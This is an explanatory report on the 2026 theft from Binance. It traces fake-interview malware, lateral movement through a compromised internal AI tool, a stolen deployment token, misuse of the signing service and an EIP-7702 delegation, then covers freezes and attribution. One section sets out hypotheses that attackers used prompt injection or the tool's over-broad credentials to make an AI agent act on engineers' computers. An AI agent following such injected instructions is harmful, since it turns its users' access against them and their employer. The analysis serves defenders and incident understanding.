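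A badge means that someone has checked an identity document. It does not show that the person in the document works for the employer named on the profile, and if that employer does not exist, an applicant has nobody to ask. Attackers who invent an employer cannot borrow a real company's reputation, but they avoid the risk that the company will find out and warn people. In the case that codedge describes, the attackers had used a real firm's name without its knowledge, and the firm published a warning on LinkedIn when it found out.

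| Date (2026) | AccuraSoftHire's development |
|---|---|
| 17 April | Somebody registers the company's web address. |
| From late April | Three recruiters join LinkedIn, about a month apart. |
| June | Job adverts begin to appear on Indeed, Glassdoor, SimplyHired and one other site. |
| July | The operators start posting server addresses through an Ethereum wallet. |
| 19 October | They post the last address that StepSecurity found. |
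| 12 and 13 November | The package library npm replaces two of the poisoned packages. |

Applicants who passed the first stage were asked to build a landing page at home with React and Redux, two common web development tools. The danger came from packages that the project downloaded from npm, the main public library for JavaScript code. Developers use npm constantly, so blocking it would stop much of a company's programming. The operators seem to have had other methods too, since StepSecurity also advises employers to look for editor settings that run a task when someone opens a project's folder, a particular browser extension, and staff who have run a "driver" sent by a recruiter.

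Two of the packages remained available for months, one for about five and the other for about seven. Counting back from mid-November, the older one must have gone up around the middle of April, close to the date on which somebody registered the web address. The operators seem to have prepared the malware and the fake employer together. npm left both packages up for months, so a package's presence in a public library is little evidence that it is safe.

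npm recorded more than 4,000 downloads of the two packages in 2026. That figure is not a count of victims. A single developer may download a package several times, and automated systems that copy or scan the library add to the total. Nor does a download show that the malware ran successfully or found anything worth stealing. The number of infected people could be far below 4,000, though a thief who wants access to one particular company needs only one.

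The malware found its server in a more unusual way, by looking up the current address in transactions that AccuraSoftHire's operators sent from an Ethereum wallet. A program with a fixed server address stops working when defenders block the address or shut the server down. AccuraSoftHire's operators could post a new address when they lost a server, and no authority could delete the old entries or shut down Ethereum. Because the entries were permanent, StepSecurity could also reconstruct the operation's history. It decoded all 609 transactions that the wallet had sent since July and found the addresses of eight servers.

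Fadda goes further than JFrog and calls the technique a close relative of one used in the Binance theft, a claim Fadda attributes to the investigations by Binance and the FBI. Both cases involved Ethereum, but the known uses are quite different. AccuraSoftHire's operators used Ethereum's public ledger to pass an address to their malware, while the Binance thieves used an Ethereum feature to take control of a wallet. Fadda also notes that AccuraSoftHire's malware shares traits with families that researchers attribute to North Korean groups. Such groups have run many fake-interview campaigns, which had infected at least 30,000 devices according to a joint advisory in September. Similarities between any two campaigns are therefore weak evidence that they had the same operators.

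The two operations also found their victims differently. AccuraSoftHire placed public adverts and dealt with whoever applied, while the "project director" sought out someone who already worked at Binance. Adverts bring in many applicants, most of whom have nothing useful to someone trying to steal billions. The direct approach takes hours of conversation per person and makes sense mainly when the attacker already knows which company to enter. The technical part could be much the same in both cases, since setting up a project runs its code regardless of how many people receive it.

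## From one laptop to the wallet team through an internal AI tool

By the end of September, the attackers controlled a computer inside Binance, but it could not move coins. *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the fake copy of pyenv on Engineer B's machine started a Z shell, the program that carries out typed commands on a Mac. The attackers could therefore do roughly what Engineer B could do on that machine. Nothing Binance has published suggests that Engineer B could deploy wallet software or send requests to the wallet-signing service.

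On 20 October the attackers used B's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more computers. One belonged to Engineer A, whose previous machine Binance had replaced in June, and the other to Engineer C, who writes wallet software. On A's computer they found a deployment token, which would let them start their own program on Binance's servers. Binance has published very little about how this step worked.

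### How intruders move inside a company

Security specialists call it lateral movement when an intruder uses one compromised computer or account to reach others in the same organisation. It works because a company has to give its staff access to its internal systems. An internal server typically checks that a request comes from a company computer and carries an employee's valid login. An intruder who controls an employee's computer can often pass both checks, and the intruder's requests look much like the employee's ordinary work.

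The intruder usually checks what the compromised account can open, looks there for credentials or a system with wider access, and uses what they find to enter another computer. Then they repeat the process there.

Two engineers' laptops rarely need to connect to each other directly, and many companies block such connections. But both laptops connect to shared services, such as email, the code library and the software the IT department uses to install updates, so a shared service is a natural path from one laptop to another. At Binance, the AI tool seems to have been that path. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* describes it as a bridge between machines.

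### Why an AI tool can lead to other computers

The simplest internal AI tool is a chatbot that answers questions about company documents. An intruder might use it to find out who works on the wallets, but it could not by itself give them access to anyone's computer. Many companies now also use agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks such as editing code, running tests or restarting a failed service. Agents need access to other systems to do these tasks.

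Such a tool often holds credentials, because it needs an account to look things up in the code library or the server logs. Giving it one powerful account for all users is easier than making it act with each user's narrower rights. If a company does this, an employee who isn't allowed to open a system may still be able to get the tool to open it. Programmers call a program in this position a "confused deputy", because someone with little authority can get it to misuse its greater authority.

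Some tools also run commands for their users, either on a server or on the user's computer. A coding agent on a laptop generally has the permissions of the person who started it, so anyone who controls the agent can do much of what that person can. If a central server sends settings, extensions or updates to copies of the agent on many laptops, an intruder who controls that server could gain access to all those laptops.

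The tool's stored conversations are another risk. Engineers asking AI tools for help paste in error messages and configuration files, which sometimes contain passwords or tokens. An intruder who could read colleagues' conversations might find credentials there without breaking into anything else.

Most of these dangers existed before AI. The systems that build a company's software or install programs on its laptops also hold powerful credentials and connect to many machines. A language model adds another danger because it takes instructions as ordinary text and can't reliably distinguish a user's request from an instruction that someone else has put in a document it reads.

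### What Binance has disclosed about the tool

In its first account, on 30 October, Binance mentioned a DevOps engineer's laptop and a service container but no AI tool. It first mentioned the tool in its report of 3 November, where it listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. In the report's entry for 20 October, Binance described the attackers using the tool from Engineer B's computer to take over the computers of A and C. Binance also reported that it had since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

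The report of 3 November leaves out nearly everything an outsider would need to explain the step:

- the tool's name, and whether Binance built it or bought it;
- the AI model behind it;
- whether it ran on a server, on engineers' laptops or on both;
- who could use it, and what it had permission to do;
- how the attackers abused it, and whether the model played any part.

Onchain Diary also points out that Binance does not explain how the attackers used the tool. This may be deliberate, since Binance is keeping some technical details confidential to avoid helping other attackers. It is reasonable to withhold a method that might work elsewhere, but there is less reason to withhold basic facts, such as whether the tool could run commands on employees' computers, especially now that Binance has rebuilt it.

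Binance's wording is limited evidence of what happened. "Compromised" normally means that intruders gained control of something, which is more than logging in to it as Engineer B would. "Tooling" might cover several programs. But the phrase comes from a one-sentence summary, and its writer may not have weighed each word. "Internal" does not show that Binance made the model, since many companies build their own tools around an outside supplier's model.

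The internal tool is different from the "popular AI coding tool" that Engineer A was looking for in June. As far as anyone has reported, that coding tool played no part in the October theft.

Some press accounts describe the AI tool's role too broadly. Constantin opens by saying that the attackers used it "to take control of the exchange's wallets", but later explains that it got them into two wallet developers' systems. Other accounts omit the tool. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, opens by saying that the attackers compromised two engineers' computers and then used a third engineer's computer for the theft. This opening is a fair short summary of June, September and 29 October, but it leaves out that the attackers had to get into Engineer A's computer a second time.

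The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* makes the strongest claim about the AI tool's role, with a headline about hackers turning Binance's AI "into a weapon". The expert, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, is more careful. Segal told the newspaper that the attackers used the tool "as part of reaching two more engineers' computers", and that this was the new element. The other steps, including a fake recruiter and a malicious file, were familiar, and "none of it required a model."

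Segal may be right that this is the first large theft publicly known to have involved the victim's own AI tool. But the 20 October step may not have required a model either. If the attackers only took credentials from the server that hosted the tool, they could have done the same with any other shared program.

### Possible explanations

Several explanations fit the few published facts. All of them are possibilities, and Binance has confirmed none.

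The tool may have run on a shared server with its own powerful credentials, including some that worked on engineers' computers. The attackers would have entered it with Engineer B's ordinary login and then used the tool's access instead of B's. This would explain how one software engineer's account led to two computers on the wallet team. Binance would have had to give the tool very wide access, a serious but not unusual mistake. The tool's permissions on 20 October would show whether this was possible. If it happened, connection records from A's and C's computers would show commands arriving under the tool's identity.

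The tool may have been an agent that could act on computers, and the attackers may have got it to follow their instructions. They could have given it these instructions through B's account, or placed them in material that A's or C's agent later read, a technique called prompt injection. The agent would then have acted with the rights of A or C, without either engineer asking it to. This is the only explanation in which the language model itself matters. Investigators could settle the question by checking the tool's stored conversations and action log for text from the attackers followed by actions that no employee had requested.

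**Stolen user sessions.** The tool may have stored the cookies or similar credentials that kept its users logged in. If the attackers could reach these, they could have acted as Engineers A and C within the tool. To get into the engineers' computers, they would also have needed the tool to be able to run commands there, or the accounts to contain something else that gave access. Login records would point to theft if they showed the same session on two computers, or in use while its owner was away.

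The attackers might also have altered the tool's own software, so that A's and C's computers received a malicious version as a normal update. They had already replaced one trusted program on B's computer, and the word "compromised" fits this explanation well. Comparing the installed files with clean copies would show whether they did. Alternatively, the tool may have played a smaller part than Binance's summary suggests. The attackers might have used it to learn which computers to target, then broken into them another way.

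These explanations can overlap. For example, an agent that follows hostile instructions does much more harm if it also has excessive access. Binance rebuilt the tool, but this does not help to choose between the explanations, because it rebuilt or replaced every system on the attackers' path. The new access controls slightly favor the explanation that the service had too much access, but any company would tighten access after such a theft.

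Binance probably has the best evidence. The attackers removed traces of the initial compromise, as Greig reports, but records on the tool's server or in a separate logging system would have been harder to erase. Binance may therefore already know the answer, but outsiders have no way to tell.

### How the attackers reached Engineer A again

After the June clean-up, Engineer A still deployed wallet software, so the new computer had to connect to the same internal services and the engineer needed new credentials for the same tasks. Within weeks, the new computer would have been about as valuable to a thief as the old one.

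The attackers also took a different route this time, coming from inside the company through a colleague's computer and a tool that Binance provided. Greater caution with search results would not have stopped them. In its account, Binance does not attribute any new mistake to Engineer A or any mistake to Engineer C.

The June clean-up may also have been incomplete, leaving an old credential or open session that still worked in October. The sequence of events is some evidence against this, because attackers who still had a way into A's computer or accounts would have had little reason to spend September interviewing Engineer B. This argument assumes that the same group was responsible in June and September. It also doesn't rule out a leftover credential or session that was too limited to use alone but helpful once the attackers were inside.

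The attackers could have worked out whose computers to look for from what the June intruder learned about the wallet team, although they might have found the same names in a staff directory or through the AI tool.

Binance does not explain why the attackers also wanted Engineer C's computer. One possible reason is that C, who wrote wallet software, probably had the code that prepares requests for the signing service. The attackers would have needed to know how to write such a request before their own program could send one. They may also have expected the security team to watch Engineer A's computer more closely after June.

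### What the deployment token gave them

After taking over A's computer, the attackers found a "container deployment permission token" on it, according to Binance's report, which Markovic quotes. The token mattered more than the computer because it worked on the servers that run the wallet programs.

Most companies require both a password and a second proof of identity to log in, such as a code from a phone or a small physical key, so a thief who has only the password cannot log in. A server normally issues a token after these checks or in place of them, so that software can work without someone logging in each time. When a program presents the token, the server checks that it is valid and what it permits, but in the simplest design it does not check who is presenting it.

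Someone who steals this kind of token can use it at any time without triggering a login request on the owner's phone. Changing the owner's password may not cancel the token, because the server treats the token as a separate credential that an administrator has to revoke. Tokens are also easier to find than passwords, because a person can memorize a password but a token has to be stored where a program can read it, often in a file on disk.

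Tokens can be safer than passwords if a company sets them up well. A password usually opens everything in an account, whereas a token can permit a single kind of action, expire within an hour, or work only from one computer. Binance has not published the limits on Engineer A's token. Muncaster quotes the report as saying that on 29 October the attackers worked from C's computer with "the credentials stolen from Wallet DevOps Engineer A". If those credentials included the token, it was not tied to A's computer, and if the attackers had copied it on 20 October, it was still valid nine days later. Binance does not say when the attackers found the token, so they may instead have copied a newer one shortly before the theft.

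Segal calls the deployment permission "over-broad". The outcome supports this, because one engineer's credentials were enough to put an unauthorised program where it could reach the signing service. But deploying wallet software was Engineer A's job, so any token that let A do it would have been dangerous if stolen. The breadth of the permission may have mattered less than the apparent lack of a required second approver.

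### How long the attackers were inside

Counting from June, Constantin writes that the attackers spent five months gaining access to employees' computers. That fairly describes the whole campaign, but it doesn't mean the access was continuous. If the clean-up worked, the attackers had no foothold at Binance between June and September.

| Starting point (2026) | Time until the theft on 29 October | Computers under the attackers' control |
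|---|---|---|
| Tampered download, June | 121 to 150 days | Engineer A's first computer, until Binance replaced it |
| Malicious assignment, September | 29 to 58 days | Engineer B's |
| Lateral movement, 20 October | 9 days | Those of Engineers A, B and C |

The Security Alliance, a non-profit group of cryptocurrency security specialists, estimates that the attackers had access for about eight weeks before the theft on 29 October, which means since around 3 September. That date matches the infection of Engineer B, not the June download, and is near the early end of the range that Binance's dates allow.

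Binance also lists the recruiter's first message and both interviews under September. If the infection happened on 3 September, the attackers went from a first message to a malicious download in about three days, unless the conversation had started in August. "About eight weeks" is loose enough to allow another week for the recruitment, which would make it easier to believe.

The estimate would help confirm the dates in Binance's report if it came from independent evidence, such as the date B's computer first contacted the attackers' server, but not if it was calculated from those dates.

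Binance has not described what the attackers did between the September infection and 20 October. They may have studied the company's systems, or waited while they prepared the later steps. Greig writes that they had begun to move laterally "by" 20 October, so they may have started earlier. Muncaster and Markovic both date the takeover of the two computers to that day.

A company can still learn of an infection that security software misses if the employee reports that something seemed wrong. Segal told The Jerusalem Post that a fake job interview discourages this, because the employee would have to admit to looking for another job on a company laptop. Segal stressed that there was no information that this had happened at Binance. Segal proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who make such reports.

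## From a deployment token to signed transfers

The attackers used Engineer A's credentials on 29 October (all times are UTC). According to Binance's chronology, they worked from Engineer C's computer between 17:15 and 19:56, deployed a container on the company's servers and ran a script that reached the wallet-signing service. The first stolen coins left nine minutes later, at 20:05.

The attackers had already prepared to receive the stolen funds on public blockchains, where anyone could have watched them. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) traces about 37 hours of preparation. The attackers withdrew about $700 in ether, Ethereum's own coin, from Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' coins to hide their origin, and used it to pay transaction fees. They then wrote a small program to empty a wallet and practiced with it on three of their own wallets, moving a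 few dollars each time.

The attackers held their last rehearsal about four hours before the attack, roughly an hour before the start of the period in which Binance says they deployed the container. They already knew what they would have the signing service sign. They had probably learned how the service worked from the engineers' computers, although they may also have tested it earlier than Binance's chronology shows.

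### Ordinary payments, starting with XRP

Between 20:05 and 20:09, 233.46 million XRP, the coin of the XRP Ledger payment network, moved from five hot wallets to a single address. The XRP was worth about $296 million, according to Whale Alert's *Binance wallet breach drains about $296 million in XRP from five wallets* (2026). Withdrawals followed on Base and Optimism, two networks built on top of Ethereum, and then on Bitcoin and Tron. The Bitcoin wallets lost 18,270 bitcoin, and the Tron wallets lost 612.7 million USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin.

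Technically, each of these transfers was an ordinary payment like those Binance sends its customers all day, with a valid signature from the wallet that held the coins.

### How the attackers got valid signatures

The attackers' container replaced the Binance program that normally sends withdrawals to the signing service. It submitted transfers to the attackers' addresses, and the service signed them as usual.

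Binance has not published what the service checked before signing. It may have trusted every program running in one part of the company's network, or required a credential that a properly deployed container receives automatically. Either way, no check for a matching customer request, a sensible amount or a familiar address stopped the transfers.

MPC did not help because the attackers never needed to collect the shares of the key. The machines holding those shares may also have had difficulty detecting a bad request. A wallet signs a hash of the transfer, a short fingerprint computed from its text, and nobody can read the recipient or the amount from a hash. If an operator sends the machines only the hash, they cannot check what they are approving, and all the protection depends on the software that sends it. It is unknown whether Binance's system worked this way.

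The public ledgers don't show whether the attackers stole a key or misused the service, because both produce the same kind of signature. Evidence of which happened has to come from inside the company or from the attackers' behaviour. Binance wrote on 30 October that it had found no evidence of a leaked private key, though this does not prove that none leaked. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack*, an outside analysis, also concluded that the evidence pointed to a compromise of the signing infrastructure.

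Blockaid's position is less clear. Its chief executive thought early on that the attackers had misused the keys, not stolen them. But FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), which introduces and translates Blockaid's incident report, describes the attackers as holding a leaked copy of the key to Binance's main Ethereum wallet. It adds that Blockaid's automated analysis confirmed the leak within 11 minutes. A stolen key is the usual cause of an obvious theft with a valid signature, so this was a reasonable inference for an automated system. But the system could not have inspected the container inside Binance, so its finding should carry little weight against Binance's own records.

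Azuma (2026), in *币安60亿美元惊天窃案流程全复盘*, gives two arguments that the attackers misused the signing system rather than stealing keys. One is that funds began moving to the attackers at almost the same time from wallets on several blockchains, with different keys and signature methods. A thief would have had to steal many keys to do that, whereas one intrusion into the system that directs all the signing would be enough. This is a strong argument, although it would fail if Binance stored all the keys in one place.

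Azuma's other argument is based on the fifty signatures that the attackers submitted in the attack on the main Ethereum wallet, although they needed only one. Azuma reasons that a thief with the key could have signed the right message at the right moment without guessing. This is less convincing, because even someone with the key cannot know which transaction number a busy wallet will have reached when a message arrives. The fifty signatures do suggest that the attackers obtained them in advance and in bulk, which fits a script sending requests to a service.

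### One signed delegation, many transfers

Binance 14, named after its label on public block explorers, lost more in one step than any other wallet. It held more than $2.5 billion in 64 assets. Emptying it with ordinary payments would have taken 64 signatures, and Donnelly points out that each would have given someone another chance to notice the theft.

The attackers avoided this with EIP-7702. An ordinary Ethereum account does only what its key signs, one transaction at a time. Since May 2025, the account's holder has also been able to sign an authorisation that contains three main items:

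(network, address of a contract, nonce)

A contract is a program stored on the blockchain. The nonce is a running count of the transactions an account has sent, and it prevents anyone from reusing an old signature. When the network accepts the authorisation, it stores a pointer to the contract in the account's record. From then on, a call to the account runs the contract's code, which can do anything the account itself could do.

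Suppose a wallet holds 10 ether, 500 units of token A and 200 units of token B. Its owner would normally sign three transactions to empty it. Now suppose a thief gets one authorisation signed with the wallet's key, naming a contract that accepts calls only from the thief and sends everything wherever the thief chooses. The thief calls the wallet once, signing with the thief's own key, and that one transaction moves all three holdings. The next day someone pays 3 ether into the wallet. The thief calls again and takes those too, without another signature from the wallet's key.

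The feature has legitimate uses, such as bundling ten payments into one transaction. Onchain Diary explains that a token approval, which many Ethereum users know, lets a contract move one kind of token up to a set amount, while a delegation gives it access to everything in the account.

Azuma rejects some early commentary that treated EIP-7702 as the flaw that let the attackers in, because the network accepts a delegation only with a valid signature from the account's own key. Anyone who could get that signature could also have taken the coins through ordinary payments, as the attackers did elsewhere. Tomlin (2026), in *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*, likewise found a delegation on at least one address and regular transfers from others. The delegation made the theft from Binance 14 faster and much harder to stop.

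### How many authorisations were there?

Accounts of the theft all give the number fifty, but for different things. The Straits Times, carrying the Reuters report, refers to "50 signing transactions". Onchain Diary examined the blockchain record and found a single transaction, at 20:20:59, that carried fifty signed authorisations. All fifty authorisations were signed with Binance 14's key and named the same contract.

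An authorisation works only if its nonce matches the wallet's count when it arrives. Binance 14 was paying customers continuously, so the count kept rising. The attackers therefore had the service sign fifty versions of the authorisation, numbered from 18,914,775 to 18,914,824, and submitted them all together. According to Donnelly, number 18,914,809 matched and the network ignored the other forty-nine.

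Onchain Diary instead writes that the batch used up all fifty numbers. EIP-7702 allows either outcome, because each accepted authorisation raises the wallet's count by one. If the numbers were listed in ascending order and the count equalled the lowest, each authorisation would have raised the count to match the next number, and all fifty would have taken effect. If they were in descending order, only one could have matched.

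Donnelly's version is more likely because it identifies the number that matched and does not require the count to have stayed at the bottom of the range while the wallet kept sending payments every few seconds. It also fits signatures obtained slightly ahead of time. If 18,914,775 was the next number due when the attackers chose their range, Binance 14 sent 34 more payments before the batch arrived. Most likely, then, one transaction carried fifty signed authorisations, and only one delegation took effect. The attackers would have gained the same control in either case, since every authorisation pointed to the same contract.

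### The sweep

At 20:24:23, three minutes and 24 seconds after the delegation, the attackers called Binance 14. One transaction moved 167,464 ether, 1.615 billion USDT and dozens of other tokens, worth about $2.53 billion altogether. It left exactly 1 ether in the wallet.

Twenty-four seconds later a second Ethereum wallet, Binance 16, sent the attackers 28,005.6 ether. The transfer was an ordinary payment without any delegation, and it went out among small customer withdrawals. Within 12 minutes of the sweep, ten more hot wallets on four blockchains had sent funds to the same address, according to FintecDaily.

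Binance 14 also controlled a separate account holding USDC, the dollar stablecoin issued by Circle. That account's rules let only Binance 14 move the money, but the attackers could now act as Binance 14. They took 780 million USDC and then another 43 million. The transfers required no new signature from a Binance key, and the account's software worked as designed.

The sweep and the USDC transfers together totaled about $3.35 billion, slightly more than half of the amount stolen. Most of the rest left through ordinary payments that the signing service approved.

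### Why suspending withdrawals did not stop the losses

Binance received an internal alert about large transfers and moved to suspend withdrawals. A suspension works against a thief who still needs the exchange to sign each payment, because no new payments are signed once the company's software stops sending requests or the signing service stops accepting them.

Once the delegation was in place, the attackers no longer needed Binance's servers, the container or the stolen credentials. They sent their calls directly to the Ethereum network, whose computers ran the attackers' contract because Binance 14's record pointed to it. Binance could not have prevented further calls by switching off its own machines.

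The suspension also did not stop Binance's own operations from sending money to Binance 14 after the sweep, Donnelly reports. Exchanges commonly collect customers' deposits from many small addresses into a few large wallets, and a program that does this automatically cannot detect that a thief now controls one of those wallets. At 21:29, with the delegation still in force, Binance posted that user funds were safe. This was true in the sense that Binance would cover the losses, but the attackers could still take coins from the wallet.

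To block further access, Binance had to use Binance 14's key to sign a new authorisation that removed the pointer. Replacing the shares of the key would not have helped, because the pointer is part of the account's public record and stays there until a new authorisation changes it.

Cancelling a delegation takes minutes on an ordinary computer with an ordinary key. Under MPC nobody has the whole key, so no engineer can open a wallet program and sign alone. The request has to pass through the shared system in a format its software accepts, and every participating machine has to process it. An exchange that never meant to delegate anything may never have prepared for a message that cancels a delegation. The exchange also has to be careful, because the intruder may still be inside the system it is using for the repair. Binance said publicly that it had to build new procedures for revoking authorisations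 and that this slowed its response.

That explanation seems incomplete, because the same service had just signed fifty authorisations for the attackers and so could evidently sign messages of this type. Perhaps the attackers' script used a lower-level route that signed any hash it received, while Binance's staff had only the approved tools for normal payments. The signing itself may also have been quick, with the company spending the time working out what had happened and whom to trust with the repair.

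The last unauthorised transfer was at 23:56, three hours and 51 minutes after the first. Binance's statement of 30 October, time-stamped 02:23, lists the revocation among the steps already taken. When Onchain Diary checked later that day, the pointer was gone. Its absence is also slight evidence against a stolen key, because a thief with the key could have signed a new delegation straight away, though by then there may have been little left in the wallet to steal.

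### What the attackers took

The table combines the amounts that Donnelly and Onchain Diary read from the public ledgers. The dollar values are approximate and use prices from 29 and 30 October. The last row is Binance's total of $6.34 billion minus the other rows.

| Asset | Amount taken | Approximate value | Can an issuer freeze it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | 2.23 billion | $2.23 billion | Yes, Tether |
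| Bitcoin | 18,270 | $1.47 billion | No |
| USDC | 823 million | $0.82 billion | Yes, Circle |
| Ether | 195,470 | $0.44 billion | No |
| XRP | 233.46 million | $0.29 billion | No |
| Everything else | More than 60 kinds of token and coin | $1.1 billion | Some of it |

"Everything else" includes 11,372 gold-backed tokens, 62.6 million RLUSD and 27.8 million USD1 (both stablecoins), 7.17 trillion PEPE (a joke currency), and the coins of several smaller networks.

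According to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026), TRM valued the transfers at $6.36 billion when they happened and at $6.23 billion when it published its findings. Falling prices caused the $130 million drop, which took about a day.

### What could be frozen

A stablecoin is an entry in a contract that its issuer controls. The issuer can freeze the tokens at an address by adding that address to the contract's blacklist. Bitcoin, ether and XRP have no issuer with that power. A regulated exchange can refuse to accept stolen bitcoin, but nobody can stop the thief from sending it to another private wallet.

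Freezing began at 21:04, 40 minutes after the sweep, according to Onchain Diary. Circle blocked all 823 million USDC at the first receiving address. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, said his company had frozen more than 1.567 billion USDT, which leaves about 660 million of the stolen USDT unfrozen. Onchain Diary also reports that the tracing company Chainalysis found the attackers had used lending services on Tron from the first hours to stay ahead of the freezes. A thief can deposit USDT in such a service and borrow a coin that nobody can freeze.

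How much a company could do about the stolen funds depended on the type of asset. Ripple froze $40.5 million of RLUSD, which it issues. Although the company is closely associated with XRP, it could do nothing about the stolen XRP, which was worth seven times as much. The Defiant's *Binance Attacker Splits $292 Million in XRP Across Six Wallets* (2026) reports that the thieves left the XRP alone for more than three days and then divided it among six new wallets.

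Estimates of the frozen total have varied little. Binance gave about $3 billion on 30 October and $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the loss, in its report of 3 November. TRM's early figure was $2.7 billion. On 23 November the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gave more than $2.9 billion, though this covers money that the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return. Nearly all the successful freezing therefore happened in the first days. After that, most of the remaining money was in coins that no issuer could block, either because the thieves had converted it or because it had been in such coins from the start.

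Donnelly put the assets that nobody could freeze at $3.33 billion. TRM estimated that the attackers still held about $2.4 billion. The two figures probably measure different things, since coins the thieves have already sold or sent through other services may no longer count as theirs. Onchain Diary reports that they moved about $242 million out through Tron in the first two days, much of it through services that exchange coins on one blockchain for coins on another.

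Three weeks later, most of the money, $2.35 billion, was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack: US$ 2.85 billion frozen and recovery uncertain* (2026). The tracing firm Elliptic had followed another $149 million, about a tenth of the stolen bitcoin, into coinjoins, which are transactions that combine many people's payments so that outsiders cannot tell who paid whom.

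### Who bore the loss, and what has come back

Binance bore the loss, promising in its update of 30 October to cover everything from its own money and from SAFU, an emergency fund it keeps for its users. Within days it had restored the backing for about 90 per cent of what customers had lost, using SAFU, part of the insurance fund for its futures market and the corporate treasury. Customers kept their full balances, but they could not withdraw normally until Binance finished lifting the freeze in late November.

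Headlines have blurred the difference between replacing the stolen coins and getting them back. Cabral reported at the end of November that Binance's "theft recovery" was complete, but the thieves had returned nothing. The company was describing its own repair work, and its assurance that user assets were "fully backed and accounted for" referred to its reserves.

Frozen tokens stay where the thieves put them until the issuer or a court acts, so they have not yet been recovered. Greig (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, that American prosecutors had obtained permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. Eleven days later, the Justice Department began forfeiture proceedings over more than $1.1 billion, asking a court to transfer ownership to the government, which can then return the assets to the victim.

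The proceedings concern more than $1 billion in USDC, according to *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto stolen by North Korean* (Casiano, 2026). That is more than the 823 million USDC Circle froze at the first address, so investigators must have found more elsewhere.

The first sizeable return came at the beginning of December. According to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026), Binance got back $28 million with the help of BitGo, the company that issues USD1. The sum matches the 27.8 million USD1 taken in the sweep of Binance 14, so Binance seems to have recovered all its stolen USD1. This is less than 0.5% of the theft. Even if courts and issuers return everything frozen by early November, Binance's own loss will be about $3.5 billion.

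## Who was behind it and how the method compares with earlier thefts

The FBI blamed North Korea on Saturday 31 October, two days after the theft and three days before Binance described the fake interviews. Its alert, quoted in The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026), said that the country "was responsible for the theft of more than $6 billion in virtual assets". The FBI named the activity TraderTraitor.

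American agencies introduced the name TraderTraitor in April 2022 for fake trading programs that North Korean hackers sent to cryptocurrency workers, often with a job offer. Most reports now use it for a group, while Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, uses it for an ongoing campaign. In either sense, the FBI's use of the name connects the Binance theft to earlier ones. *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, identifies TraderTraitor as the culprit in the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

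The FBI said the thieves were converting the stolen coins mainly into ether and would probably move them next through decentralised finance (DeFi), meaning trading and lending programs that run on a blockchain, and through instant swap services. It published a list of addresses holding stolen coins to get exchanges and other companies to block those addresses. Several platforms replied that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone's transactions, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026).

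A list of addresses helps an exchange refuse stolen money, but it does not prove who controls those addresses. Press coverage of the alert mentions no malware sample, server or named person connecting North Korea to Binance's computers. The FBI may have such evidence from Binance or from intelligence work it does not want to expose, so its judgement deserves considerable weight, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

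### What the stolen funds add

Two blockchain-tracing firms, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, named TraderTraitor before the FBI did. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) appeared about thirteen and a half hours after the first coins left. It based its assessment on blockchain activity after the theft, so it did not depend on anything Binance later found on its engineers' laptops.

Tracers identify a thief mainly by looking for connections with earlier cases. The strongest evidence is a shared address, for instance when coins from a new theft arrive in a wallet that already holds coins from an old one. A shared routine, such as using the same services in the same order, is weaker evidence because other thieves can copy it.

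According to Chainalysis's account of the first hour, the attackers moved $500 million in stablecoins into a wallet set up to exchange them for coins that nobody could freeze. In nearly 20 minutes they exchanged $325 million of the stablecoins for $285 million of ether, giving up $40 million, or 12 per cent, to finish before the issuers could freeze the stablecoins. Ten minutes later they sent the remaining $175 million to other wallets.

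That speed shows preparation, but any well-organised thief would want to offload stablecoins quickly. The later laundering is more distinctive. By 2 November, the tracing firm Elliptic had counted about 12,000 wallets, 11 blockchains and 40,000 transactions, and the money was entering a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, reaching 12,000 wallets would take about three and a half days, roughly the time since the theft, so the process must have run almost without a break. Pierce Vaughn of Chainalysis told Greig that the next phase began automatically whenever a wallet received funds.

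The hackers may not have run this process themselves. Michael Barnhart of DTEX, who has tracked North Korean hackers for years, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen coins to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. He said people who think they are watching North Korea move the money are "actually just watching Chinese launderers at work."

If Barnhart is right, much of the trail is evidence about the launderers rather than the thieves. The launderers could have other clients, whose thefts would leave a similar trail. The speed of the handover still points towards TraderTraitor, because Barnhart considers it unusual even among North Korean groups. The transfers before the handover are also better evidence of who the thieves were than the thousands that came after it.

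The two firms' agreement is some evidence that they are right, since both published before the FBI and were not repeating its conclusion. But they used the same public ledgers and probably compared them with many of the same earlier cases, so one mistaken assumption could mislead both.

### North Korea's denial

Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korean leader Kim Jong Un and a senior ruling party official, denied the accusation in a statement dated 2 November. The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026) quotes her as calling it a "grave political provocation". According to Greig, she also wrote that North Korea opposes "all sorts of malicious acts in cyberspace".

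A senior official at South Korea's unification ministry told reporters that this was her first statement on a hacking accusation. North Korea's foreign ministry usually responds to such accusations. The official saw the change as a sign that North Korea took the matter seriously and cared about being seen as a "normal state".

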